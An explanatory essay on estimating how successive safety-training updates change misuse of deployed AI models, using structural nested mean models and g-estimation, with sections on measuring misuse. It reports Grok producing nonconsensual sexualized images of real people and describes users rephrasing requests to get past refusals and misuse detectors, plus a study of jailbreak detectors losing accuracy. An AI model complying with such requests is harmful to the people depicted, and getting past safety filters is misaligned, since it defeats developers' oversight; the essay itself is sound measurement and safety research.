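# Estimating how a sequence of safety-training updates changes misuse of a deployed AI model, with structural nested mean models and g-estimation

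## The question, and the ideas needed to ask it

A safety-training update is a retraining of a deployed AI model meant to reduce harmful assistance, such as help with fraud or working malware. Developers release several updates over a model's life, then want to know how much each one changed misuse and what misuse would be now if they had withheld some of them. Structural nested mean models and g-estimation are statistical tools for answering such questions. A structural nested mean model is a set of equations for what each treatment in a sequence adds to the average of some later outcome, and g-estimation is a procedure for estimating the unknown numbers in those equations from data. James Robins developed both for epidemiology, where the treatments were drugs and workplace exposures.

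Comparing misuse before and after each release does not answer the question. In response to an update, some users give up and others start probing (sending requests that test what the model will refuse). The developer decides when and where to release the next update based partly on the traffic (who uses the model, how often and with what requests). The earlier update also continues to affect misuse, which is called carryover. After a third update, the misuse figures mix the effects of all three with the developer's reasons for releasing them.

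The unit of analysis is a cohort, a group of accounts that the analyst follows over time, such as the accounts in one region and subscription tier. The outcome is the cohort's misuse rate, defined as detected misuse per 100,000 conversations.

### Potential outcomes

A potential outcome is the misuse a cohort would show under a given sequence of updates, whether or not it received that sequence. With two updates, each either released (1) or withheld (0), a cohort has four potential outcomes, Y(0,0), Y(1,0), Y(0,1) and Y(1,1). Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, use the same notation for HIV patients who may receive antiretroviral drugs at two times.

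Suppose a cohort's misuse rate would be 60 with neither update, 45 with only the first, 50 with only the second and 40 with both. The first update then lowers misuse by 15 without the second and by 10 with it. These are two different effects of the same update. Hernán and Robins (2020) explain in *Causal Inference* that when treatment repeats over time, there are as many causal effects as pairs of treatment strategies, and an effect is well defined only once the analyst has named the pair. The number of strategies grows quickly. With two treatments and one yes-or-no measurement between them, Richardson and Rotnitzky count eight: four fixed sequences and four in which the second treatment depends on the measurement. Releasing the second update only where probing has risen is a strategy of the second kind.

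The combined effect of both updates does split neatly:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

In the example, −20 = −5 + (−15). Each term on the right is the difference one update makes when earlier updates are left as they were and later ones are withheld. Structural nested mean models use this split. A blip is the average of one such difference among cohorts that received the update.

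The records contain only one of the four numbers. If the cohort received both updates, the developer observes 40 and never sees the 60, the 45 or the 50. Hernán and Robins give the example of a patient who dies five days after a heart transplant. Whether the transplant killed him depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. Analysts therefore estimate averages over many patients, or here over many cohorts, instead of individual effects. Even estimating averages requires assuming that a cohort's observed outcome equals its potential outcome under the sequence of updates it received. Epidemiologists call this consistency. The notation also assumes that one cohort's misuse does not depend on which updates other cohorts received. Users who share workarounds across regions can violate this assumption.

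A cohort's history is everything the developer has recorded about it before a given update decision, including the earlier updates.

### Traffic as confounder, mediator and collider

Three words from causal inference describe the ways in which a further variable can sit between an update and misuse.

A confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome. For example, if a developer sends an update first to regions with a wave of fraud, those regions may show more misuse than the others even if the update reduces it.

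A mediator is a variable through which a treatment affects an outcome. For example, if an update makes the model refuse more, and misuse falls because discouraged users stop probing, then the amount of probing is a mediator.

A collider is a common effect of two other variables. Probing is a collider because it rises both when an update brings new refusals and when more users arrive with bad intentions.

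A collider causes bias only when an analyst holds it fixed. Suppose the analyst compares only cohorts with heavy probing. The update itself may have caused the probing in an updated cohort, while ill-intentioned users are the more likely cause in a cohort that did not get the update. The updated cohorts in this comparison therefore tend to have better-behaved users, and they show less misuse even if the update did nothing to reduce it.

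Traffic can be all of these at once, which is easier to see in a diagram where arrows stand for direct influence. The diagram has four items in time order: the first update (A₁), traffic (L), the second update (A₂) and misuse (Y). Each item has an arrow to every later one. A fifth item, users' intent (U), is hidden because nobody records it. Intent has one arrow to traffic and one to misuse, since people who mean harm both probe more and do more harm.

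There is no arrow from intent to either update. This assumes that the developer reacts to recorded traffic and to nothing else that bears on misuse. Hernán and Robins warn that observational data cannot establish whether such an arrow is absent, so the assumption has to rest on knowledge of how the developer makes release decisions.

Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, list three properties that together make a variable troublesome in a study of repeated treatment, and traffic has them all:

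1. It is associated with misuse, both because probing sometimes succeeds and because the same intent lies behind probing and misuse.
2. It predicts the next update, because the developer responds to it.
3. The last update changed it.

Ordinary regression gives wrong answers, whether or not the analyst adjusts for traffic, when updates change traffic, the developer considers traffic when scheduling releases, and traffic is related to misuse. If updates didn't change traffic, the analyst could adjust for it in the usual way. If the developer ignored traffic when scheduling releases, or if traffic were unrelated to misuse, the analyst could leave it out.

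### The dialysis patients

Vansteelandt and Joffe motivate the method with a medical problem that has the same structure. Patients with end-stage kidney disease who are on dialysis tend to be anaemic. Doctors treat the anaemia with erythropoietin alpha (EPO), a drug that stimulates the body to make red blood cells, and monitor it by measuring the haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells. The research question is how long-term EPO treatment affects mortality.

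EPO raises haematocrit, and patients with a low haematocrit typically get higher doses next time. Sicker patients tend to have a lower haematocrit and are also more likely to die, for reasons that are poorly recorded. Leaving haematocrit out of the analysis therefore means comparing patients on high later doses with healthier patients on low ones, which makes the drug look worse than it is. Holding haematocrit fixed corrects that comparison but distorts the estimated effect of the early dose, because it removes whatever benefit early EPO has through raising haematocrit. Worse, haematocrit is affected by both the early dose and underlying illness, so holding it fixed creates an association between early dose and death even if the drug has no effect on anyone's survival.

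This problem has almost the same structure as the medical one, with the update corresponding to the drug, probing to haematocrit, intent to underlying illness and misuse to death. One difference is that doctors set doses patient by patient, so some patients get higher doses than others with similar histories. A developer can update every cohort on the same day, in which case no cohort with the same history could have gone without the update. This violates a condition called positivity.

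### Where the method came from

Robins reached this problem through occupational medicine. Richardson and Rotnitzky recount that he helped found an occupational health clinic at Yale and testified in workers' compensation cases, where lawyers regularly asked him whether it was "more probable than not" that a chemical had caused a worker's death. He took biostatistics classes to learn how to answer. Most biostatisticians at the time held that only randomized trials could give evidence of causation, but no one would run a trial that randomly assigned workers to be exposed to poisons.

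In 1982 a paper by Ethel Gilbert drew Robins to the healthy worker survivor effect. Healthier employees stay in their jobs longer and so accumulate more exposure, which can make a harmful substance look less harmful than it is. Employment status plays the same role here as haematocrit does among dialysis patients. Ill health drives people out of work and predicts death, leaving work ends the exposure, and the exposure may itself have made them leave. *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (Robins, 1986) addressed this effect and extended the theory of potential outcomes from single treatments to sequences. Statisticians found the paper difficult. Robins's work on the subject did not appear in a major statistical journal until 1992, after many rejections.

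Robins's central idea was to treat the data as a set of nested randomized trials. The first trial tests the first treatment. Then, within each group of subjects who share the same first treatment and the same measurement afterwards, another trial tests the second treatment. With yes-or-no variables, this makes five trials. In the case of safety updates, one of the inner trials would include only cohorts that received the first update and then showed heavy probing. It would compare those that then received the second update with those that did not. With observational data, this approach is valid only if the recorded history contains whatever drove the treatment decisions.

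Three families of techniques grew out of this. Together they are called g-methods, where the "g" refers to generalized treatment regimes. Applied to safety-training updates, they work as follows.

- The g-formula predicts average misuse under a chosen sequence of updates by averaging over the traffic which the earlier updates in that sequence would produce.
- Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to cohorts whose updates were unlikely given their history, so that in the reweighted data traffic no longer predicts the next update.
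- G-estimation looks for the effect sizes which, once subtracted from observed misuse, leave a remainder unrelated to who received each update, given history.

In *An Introduction to G Methods*, Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2017) apply all three g-methods to invented data for a million HIV patients. Each patient has two rounds of possible treatment, a viral load measurement just before the second, and a count of CD4 immune cells at the end. They built the data so that treating in both rounds raises the count by 50 cells per cubic millimetre compared with never treating. Regression gives 60.9 without adjusting for viral load and 42.6 after adjusting for it, while each g-method gives 50.0.

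The g-formula result is a pair of weighted averages. Among patients untreated in the first round, 39 percent went on to have an elevated viral load. Patients untreated in both rounds averaged 119.65 cells if their viral load was elevated and 87.29 if it was not, and weighting these by 0.39 and 0.61 gives about 100. Among patients treated in the first round, 61 percent had an elevated viral load, so the averages for those treated in both rounds, 162.83 and 130.18, combine to about 150. The data only illustrate the arithmetic. In real patients, a high viral load does not go with a high CD4 count. The method works because it weights each average by the mix of viral loads that follows from that first treatment, whereas regression compares patients at the same viral load and so removes a consequence of the first treatment from the comparison.

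To use the g-formula with many measurements instead of one, the analyst has to model both how traffic evolves and how misuse depends on it. This creates a problem that Richardson and Rotnitzky describe as the "null paradox". If the treatments do nothing, standard models for the two parts generally cannot both be correct, and together they imply an effect. Given enough data, the analyst is then practically certain to report an effect that does not exist. Robins introduced structural nested models to avoid this problem, with versions for the mean of an outcome in 1989 and 1994. Their parameters describe the treatment effects directly, and all of them equal zero when no treatment strategy would change the average outcome. This is valuable for safety training because an update could plausibly change refusals in testing without changing misuse.

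### Published applications

Even in medicine, Vansteelandt and Joffe found applications of structural nested models relatively infrequent, and thought this unfortunate. Naimi and colleagues attribute the slow uptake of g-methods in general to difficult concepts and technical detail. Still, there are current examples. *Assessing the Impact of Periodontal Therapy on Tooth Loss* applies g-estimation of a structural nested mean model to Danish registers to estimate how gum treatment in one year affects the number of teeth extracted in later years.

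Technology companies have studied a related problem. *Treatment Effect Learning Under Sequential Randomization* (2025), from Meta, combines the g-formula with machine learning for online experiments that assign treatments repeatedly. Its causal diagram contains carryover, confounding and a collider much like the one described above. The closest work on AI models may be *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), which studies how the quality of successive model versions affects engagement rather than misuse. Each new version reaches all users at once, so the design relies on differences in what people used the model for beforehand.

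As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply structural nested mean models or g-estimation to safety-training updates. The statistical results are well established, but applying them to misuse relies on an analogy in which cohorts take the place of patients. The analogy may be weakest for the outcome, because a developer can count only the misuse it detects, whereas a hospital knows which of its patients have died.

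## How misuse is counted, and why the count can move when misuse does not

G-estimation requires one misuse figure for each cohort and period, but an update can change that figure without changing how much harmful help people get. For instance, the update may drive away harmless users or lead other users to phrase requests in ways the developer's detector misses.

### Four outcomes

The word "misuse" covers at least four outcomes, and a developer's logs contain some of them more fully than others.

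| Outcome | One case | What the logs contain |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | A request for harmful help | The request, but not the reason for it |
| Harmful completions | A response that gives such help | The full response |
| Accounts involved | An account with at least one attempt or completion | The account, but not the person behind it |
| Harm in the world | A defrauded victim, an infected computer | Almost nothing |

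To count attempts, someone has to guess at intent, since a student and a criminal may ask the same question about malware. Completions are easier to count because the response is in the log, but someone still has to judge it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studies sexualized images of real people that Grok, the social network X's AI system, made without their consent. The researchers had an AI model read 50,041 conversations in which Grok had produced an image. For each one, the model gave separate yes-or-no labels for whether the user had asked for a nonconsensual sexualized image and whether Grok had complied. Both labels were "yes" in 2,643 conversations, or 5.3 percent. When the researchers combined the model's labels with human annotation, their estimate fell to about 3 percent.

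Most real-world harm happens outside the logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who wrote messages with ChatGPT and then reached their targets by text message and social media. OpenAI's logs contain the messages but don't show who lost money. Developers investigate some cases further, but they don't choose them at random. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel rather than as typical misuse, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

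After an update, attempts may rise because refused users try again, while completions fall and the number of accounts involved stays the same. It makes sense to use harmful completions as the outcome and treat attempts as part of traffic, where they appear as probing.

### Conversations, accounts and cohorts

The measured size of a problem also depends on whether we count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in the same traffic, about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week and 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

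A conversation is a better unit than a single response because the harm may lie in how the two sides relate, which is why Fontana and colleagues analysed whole exchanges. But a conversation can also be too small. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a message may seem harmless on its own while a pattern across several conversations is worrying. If a user splits the writing of malware into ten innocent-looking conversations, a count of harmful conversations may be zero. Conversations are also too short for studying a sequence of updates. The unit in a structural nested mean model has to last long enough to have a history, but most conversations end within hours and rarely span even one update.

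Accounts last over time, and each has its own history, but one person can run several accounts, hundreds of employees at a company can share one, and someone whose account the developer has closed can open another. Accounts also provide less information than their number suggests. If the developer updates a whole region at once, a single release decision determines when every account there gets the update, even if there are a million of them.

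Developers make such decisions at the cohort level, and a cohort continues to exist when some of its accounts close. But each cohort has to be large. At a misuse rate of 50 per 100,000, a cohort with 10,000 conversations a month should have about 5 cases, and chance alone will often make that 3 or 7. With a million conversations a month, it should have about 500, and chance typically moves the count by only 20 or so. Real counts vary more than this because misuse comes in bursts from a few busy accounts.

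### When the update changes the denominator

Suppose a cohort has 500 misuse cases in 1,000,000 conversations before an update. After the update, many harmless users leave because the new refusals annoy them, and the cohort has 420 cases in 700,000 conversations.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse cases | 500 | 420 | −16% |
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | −30% |
| Cases per 100,000 conversations | 50 | 60 | +20% |

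The misuse rate rises by a fifth while the number of misuse cases falls by 16 percent. If nothing else changed between the two periods, both changes are effects of the update. G-estimation would find an effect of +10 on the rate and −80 on the number of cases. A randomized trial would not settle which to report, because they measure different things. The rate per conversation measures how common misuse is in the remaining traffic. A developer who wants to know how much harmful help its product gives needs the number of cases.

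Raw totals also have a drawback, because large cohorts have more cases than small ones. The analyst can divide by something the update cannot change, such as the number of accounts in the cohort on the day before release. If the cohort above had 200,000 accounts on that day, misuse falls from 250 to 210 per 100,000 enrolled accounts, which is again 16 percent. This measure leaves out accounts opened later, including those of banned users who come back. It also requires the analyst to keep inactive accounts in the denominator and record no cases for them while they are inactive. Determining whether their owners stopped misusing AI or moved their misuse elsewhere is a separate causal problem.

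Some published figures use a denominator even further from conversations, such as revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's stock market filing that customers whose use broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A share of revenue gives the most weight to the customers who spend the most, and nobody can convert it into a misuse rate without knowing how much the rule-breaking customers used the model.

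### Success per attempt

Measuring how often attempts succeed, regardless of traffic, is not enough to tell whether the update made the model harder to misuse. A smaller share of attempts should succeed if the model is harder to misuse, but the update also changes who makes the attempts. In the following invented example, the totals are again 500 and 420 cases, and they come from casual users, who give up easily, and persistent users, who keep trying.

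| | Attempts before | Successes before | Attempts after | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Persistent users | 200 | 180 (90%) | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| All users | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 650 | 420 (65%) |

The update lowers the success rate by ten points in each group, yet the overall success rate rises from 50 to 65 percent because most casual users stop trying, while persistent users, who succeed more often, try more than twice as often as before. This is post-treatment bias, the error that comes from holding fixed, or selecting on, something the update changed. Here the analyst has looked only at attempts, and the update changed who makes them and how often. Random assignment does not prevent this bias, because it makes the users with and without the update comparable, but not the attempts they later make.

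The estimate for Grok is conditional in a similar way. The 3 percent is the share of abusive conversations among those in which Grok produced an image, so a request that it refused without making an image appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The roughly 1,500 abusive conversations are 74 per 100,000 of the about 2 million that Fontana and colleagues collected, but 3,000 per 100,000 of those with an image. Restricting image generation, for example to paying users, would reduce both the number of abusive images and the total number of images, so the share could rise or fall.

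In October 2025, OpenAI published a rare estimate of how a safety update changed a model's behavior in real use. The company had retrained GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. It estimated that, compared with the August 15 version, the update reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65 percent in challenging conversations about mental health. This figure measures poor responses to people who may be ill, not misuse. It also covers only challenging mental health conversations, so if the update changed which people have them or how long they stay in them, the estimate compares the two versions on different conversations. OpenAI had also begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which could also have changed the mix.

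The figures also don't give the number of poor responses that the update prevented, because OpenAI published the reduction without the rates before and after it. The 0.07 percent figure is the share of weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not the model responded well to them.

The same update has a different measured effect on other conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on identical sets of test conversations, including new sets that the company later ran on the older model. On mental health, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27 to 93 percent, so failures fell by 90 percent. Failures fell much less on the tests closest to misuse, by 29 percent on requests for help with non-violent crime and by 24 percent on violent crime. OpenAI built the tests from cases that earlier models handled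 badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Using the same prompts makes the comparison between versions fair in that respect, but it leaves out how users respond to the update.

### When the update changes the detector's accuracy

Suppose there are 100 true cases of misuse both before and after an update, and the detector never raises a false alarm. Before the update, it catches 80 of them. Afterwards, users rephrase their requests to get past the new refusals, and the detector, which was trained on the old phrasings, catches only 60. Detected misuse falls by 25 percent even though actual misuse has not changed. An analyst applying g-estimation to these counts would attribute the fall to the update.

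A little algebra separates the two parts. Let M₁ and M₀ be the true number of cases with and without the update, and s₁ and s₀ the shares that the detector catches. The effect on detected misuse is then

s₁M₁ − s₀M₀ = s₀(M₁ − M₀) + (s₁ − s₀)M₁

The first term is the true effect, scaled down because the detector misses some cases. The second comes entirely from the change in the detector's accuracy. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is −0.2 × 100 = −20.

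A loss of detector accuracy creates a false effect only when accuracy depends on the update. Rephrasing can cause this, and so can the new model's style, since a detector that learned to recognize the old model's harmful responses may miss them in different wording. If accuracy instead drops from 80 to 60 percent in both updated and non-updated cohorts, because new tricks spread everywhere at once, comparing the two in the same month still shows no difference when there is none, though a real effect looks smaller than it is.

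False alarms can also move the count, because misuse is rare enough that they can outnumber true cases. Suppose the misuse rate is 50 per 100,000 conversations, and a detector catches 80 percent of cases but also flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it flags 40 true cases and about 100 harmless ones. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.08 percent, perhaps because the new model avoids words that used to trigger the detector, the total falls from about 140 to 120. This looks like a 14 percent reduction in misuse, even though neither misuse nor the share of it caught has changed. OpenAI noted the same difficulty with its mental health figures and compared it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

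In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly real detectors lose accuracy on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. They could not use a developer's private traffic, so they assembled a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 prompts from a website where visitors voted on what worked. The researchers drew ten for each day, half the time in proportion to each prompt's votes and half the time in proportion to how fast its votes were rising. The other 900 jailbreaks came from online forums, and the harmless requests came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

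A detector trained on the first month and then left unchanged missed a growing share of jailbreaks, rising from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent over the next nine months. A second version was retrained every week on its own past verdicts. With both set to flag 0.1 percent of harmless requests, the retrained detector caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the unchanged one caught 95.8 percent. Retraining on human labels brought no further gain.

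A loss of about five points in nine months is far less than the invented drop from 80 to 60. It would make 100 cases look like roughly 95 even if misuse stayed constant. But the study probably understates how much an update can reduce detection. The researchers assumed that attackers do not adapt to the detector, and they included only jailbreaks that fit in a single message and work with any harmful request, which change slowly. The weekly retrained detector caught only 10 and 14 percent of the prompts that drew harmful responses from two kinds of machine-generated attack that were not in the dataset. If an update pushes users from familiar jailbreaks to something new, the detected count could fall sharply while misuse continues.

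### When the rules change too

Developers also change what they look for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 and gave violations of its usage policy as the only ground. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million, but also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million.

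The almost eightfold rise in bans over six months does not show that misuse rose as much. Anthropic does not report the total number of accounts or split the bans by reason. More of the bans seem to have been mistakes, since Anthropic reversed 42,000 after 398,000 appeals. That is 11 percent of appeals, compared with 3 percent in the previous half-year. Bans also change later traffic, so the number of bans is partly an outcome and partly an intervention.

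Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material also rose, from 613 items in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second half and 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Anthropic at first relied on hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, and later added classifiers that recognize new ones. The classifiers don't account for most of the increase, because hash matching alone produced 12,614 of the 2026 reports, about twenty times the total from a year earlier. More users, a longer list of fingerprints or more abuse could all explain that growth, and the published figures are not detailed enough to distinguish between these causes.

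### Measuring every version in the same way

An analyst with access to the logs can do better by ignoring the detector's original verdicts and running one frozen detector on the stored logs of every version and period. This removes the effect of changes in the rules and software, but not the effect of rephrasing. The detector in the jailbreak study got worse even though it was unchanged. The analyst should therefore train the detector on examples from all periods, including the most recent, before freezing it and applying it to the earliest logs.

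The logs also have to be complete. Fontana and colleagues could not assess 1,436 conversations because the images were missing, probably removed by users or by X. That is almost as many as the roughly 1,500 abusive conversations they found, and removed images may well be abusive more often than the rest.

OpenAI used an AI model with fixed instructions to grade about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The table gives disallowed responses per 100,000 responses in real use, for four categories and four successive models.

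| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |

These may be the closest published figures to a misuse rate over several releases, but they don't estimate the effect of each release. New models differ in much more than safety training, and traffic also changed between periods. The figure for the typical category varied more within one model's lifetime than between models, although changes to the model's standing instructions contributed to that. The sample leaves out business and programming customers, temporary chats, and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data. If an update led people with bad intentions to switch to temporary chats, the measured rate would fall without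 any drop in misuse.

Giving each model the same prompts removes the effect of changes in traffic. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. For hate, the rate in real use was 17.8 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2. Replaying those conversations with GPT-5.4 gave 25.1, but the rate in real use after GPT-5.4's release was 39.0. The gap could come from new prompts or from differences between the replay and the real product. To tell which, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Across categories, they traced most of the largest errors to the replay itself. Changed prompts alone would have put the estimates off by a factor of at most about 2.5.

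A replay measures less of an update's effect than a blip does, because it holds traffic fixed. It misses users who would have given up after a refusal or tried again with a cleverer prompt. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) identifies such adaptation as a major concern and reports that the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Replayed prompts also become less representative of current use as they age. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) gave five OpenAI models the same roughly 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. For the three newest models, the results predicted failure rates in real use to within a factor of about three on average. The errors were much larger for failures that mostly occur when a model works with tools, which people rarely asked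 models to do in 2023.

To measure the detector's accuracy, the analyst draws a random sample of conversations from every model version and period, and people label them without knowing which version wrote the responses. The sample has to include conversations that the detector did not flag, because checking only flagged ones reveals false alarms but not missed cases. At a misuse rate of 50 per 100,000, 10,000 random conversations contain only about five cases, so it helps to sample more heavily from conversations that the detector scored as suspicious, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Human labels also contain errors. In OpenAI's work on mental health, the clinicians who judged the model's responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

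With these labels the analyst can correct the counts. If a detector catches a share s of true cases and flags a share f of harmless conversations, and the true share of misuse is p, then the flagged share is q = sp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The analyst has to estimate s and f separately for each version and period, and for each language or region where they may differ. If only some cohorts have the update, a single correction for the whole month would leave the false effect in place. In the example without false alarms, dividing 80 by 0.8 and 60 by 0.6 gives 100 both times, so the apparent effect disappears.

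The correction adds its own uncertainty, which the margin of error of the final estimate has to include. If the labelled sample shows only that the detector catches between 55 and 65 percent of cases after the update, then 60 detected cases could mean anywhere from 92 to 109 true ones. An update that prevented 8 percent of misuse would be indistinguishable from one that did nothing.

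## How users react to safety changes, and why ordinary comparisons then fail

Even a perfectly measured misuse count depends on how users react to a safety change and how the developer then responds to them. Both reactions occurred within a few weeks on X, where anyone could ask Grok's public account to edit a photo and Grok posted the result as a reply.

### Grok on X

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photos. These requests multiplied after December 31, when Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million between December 31 and January 8, about fourteen times as many. They trace the jump to Musk's post, so it can be explained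 without a change in the model.

X responded to the outcry by limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying users on January 8. On January 14, it announced a block on editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. The German broadcaster DW reported that X had also begun to refuse some image requests based on the user's location.

These measures limited who could use a feature and filtered what they could get from it. xAI, the company behind Grok, may have retrained the model too, but X's safety team described the block only as "technological measures". The episode is therefore much better evidence of how users react to restrictions than of what safety training does.

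Some users adapted their requests. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. By February and March, users asked for swimwear in only 5.2 percent of the abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues sampled, and for a sexualized outfit of some kind in 54.1 percent. That would fit a shift from bikinis to costumes, although Fontana and colleagues have no figures from before the block.

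Other users could go elsewhere. When X introduced the paywall, the separate Grok app still made pictures without a subscription (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). The non-profit AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on January 19 and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity (Desmarais, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). These reports do not track individual users from X to the app or website, so they do not show how much of this was displacement (misuse moving to another product, account or provider) and how much was already there.

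A few users can have a large effect on total measured misuse. The 1,526 abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for 20.3 percent of them. If those nine had given up or moved to another service, measured misuse would have fallen by about a fifth, even if Grok had responded to everyone else exactly as before.

### Why the Grok figures do not form a series

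It is tempting to line up the published percentages and read them as a decline.

| Measured by | Dates | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Dec 25 – Jan 1 | Images with people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec 29 – Jan 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% |
| The New York Times | Jan 1 – 7 | Sexualized images of women | at least 41% |
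| AI Forensics | Jan 13 – 14 | Images with people in minimal attire | under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Feb 19 – Mar 27 | Conversations where a user asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok complied | about 3% |

The second and third rows cover almost the same days and differ by 24 points. Conger and colleagues made the *Times* estimate, which was deliberately conservative and covered only women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. If definitions alone can make this much difference within one week, the drop from 53 to 3 percent over three months cannot be read as a trend. "Minimal attire" includes pictures that users request of themselves in swimming trunks and pictures of invented people, who can't be victims. The last row excludes many such images and counts conversations instead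 of images. Fontana and colleagues warn that all their data come from after the January measures, so without a comparable earlier period they cannot tell whether the abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

The two AI Forensics figures do share a definition. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, reported the 53 percent from a sample of 20,000 images, and AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported the fall to under 10 percent. AI Forensics takes the fall as a sign that X had installed some safeguards, but the paywall had also changed who was requesting images. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*, verified users made 22 percent of the images before January 9 and virtually all of them afterwards.

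A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 10 percent of verified users' images had shown minimal attire all along. To give 53 percent overall, the share among everyone else's images must have been

(0.53 − 0.22 × 0.10) / 0.78 ≈ 0.65

This number is plausible. If it is right, excluding the unverified users would have cut the overall share from 53 to 10 percent even if Grok had treated every request as before. A filter probably caused some of the drop, since X announced one on January 14, but separating its effect from the paywall's would require the shares for verified and unverified users before the paywall.

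A percentage also doesn't show the size of the surge. Six of the eight days in Bouchaud's sample came before December 31, and about half the images already showed people in minimal attire. If that share stayed about the same while the total number of images rose fourteenfold, the number showing people in minimal attire also rose about fourteenfold, but a chart of the share would have been nearly flat.

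### WildChat and the June 2023 update

A longer record exists for ChatGPT. From April 2023, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models through a public website in return for permission to publish the conversations. Their dataset, *WildChat*, has about a million conversations up to May 2024.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, used a program called Detoxify to score the toxicity of users' messages and the model's responses in these conversations over time. They measured change with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random value from one group is higher than a random value from another, minus the probability that it is lower. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither group tends to be higher. The toxicity of users' messages stayed about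 the same, with an average delta of −0.04. The toxicity of the model's responses dropped in June 2023, with a delta of −0.217, and stayed down apart from a small rise in the last month. If no two scores are equal, −0.217 means that a randomly chosen response from the later period scores lower than one from the earlier period about 61 percent of the time.

Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to model updates and conclude that safety mechanisms improved while users' attempts did not change. Zhao and colleagues had already noticed the drop and attributed it primarily to an OpenAI update on June 27, 2023. This explanation is plausible because the change was abrupt, appeared on the model's side of the conversation and not the users', and happened at about the time of a known update.

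Several details make the size of the effect uncertain, though. If June as a whole already differed from May, an update on June 27 can explain only the part of that difference that arose in the last four days of the month. The researchers also suspended the GPT-4 version of the website from July to October to save money, so the mix of models, and perhaps of users, changed right after the update. Creo and colleagues also analysed a sample divided as evenly as possible among ordinary conversations, conversations where only the user was toxic, and conversations where both sides were. The last two categories depend on how the model responded, which an update changes, so a drop can still appear in this sample, but its size need not match the drop in real traffic.

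The finding that users stayed the same is also less firm than it sounds. The average delta of −0.04 has a standard deviation of 0.18, so some months must have changed by much more than the average. A strong reaction could also leave the average stable. If half of the toxic users left after the update and the other half sent twice as many messages, the total would stay the same. Nobody could check this reliably in WildChat, because people did not need an account and the dataset identifies them only by hashed IP addresses and browser details.

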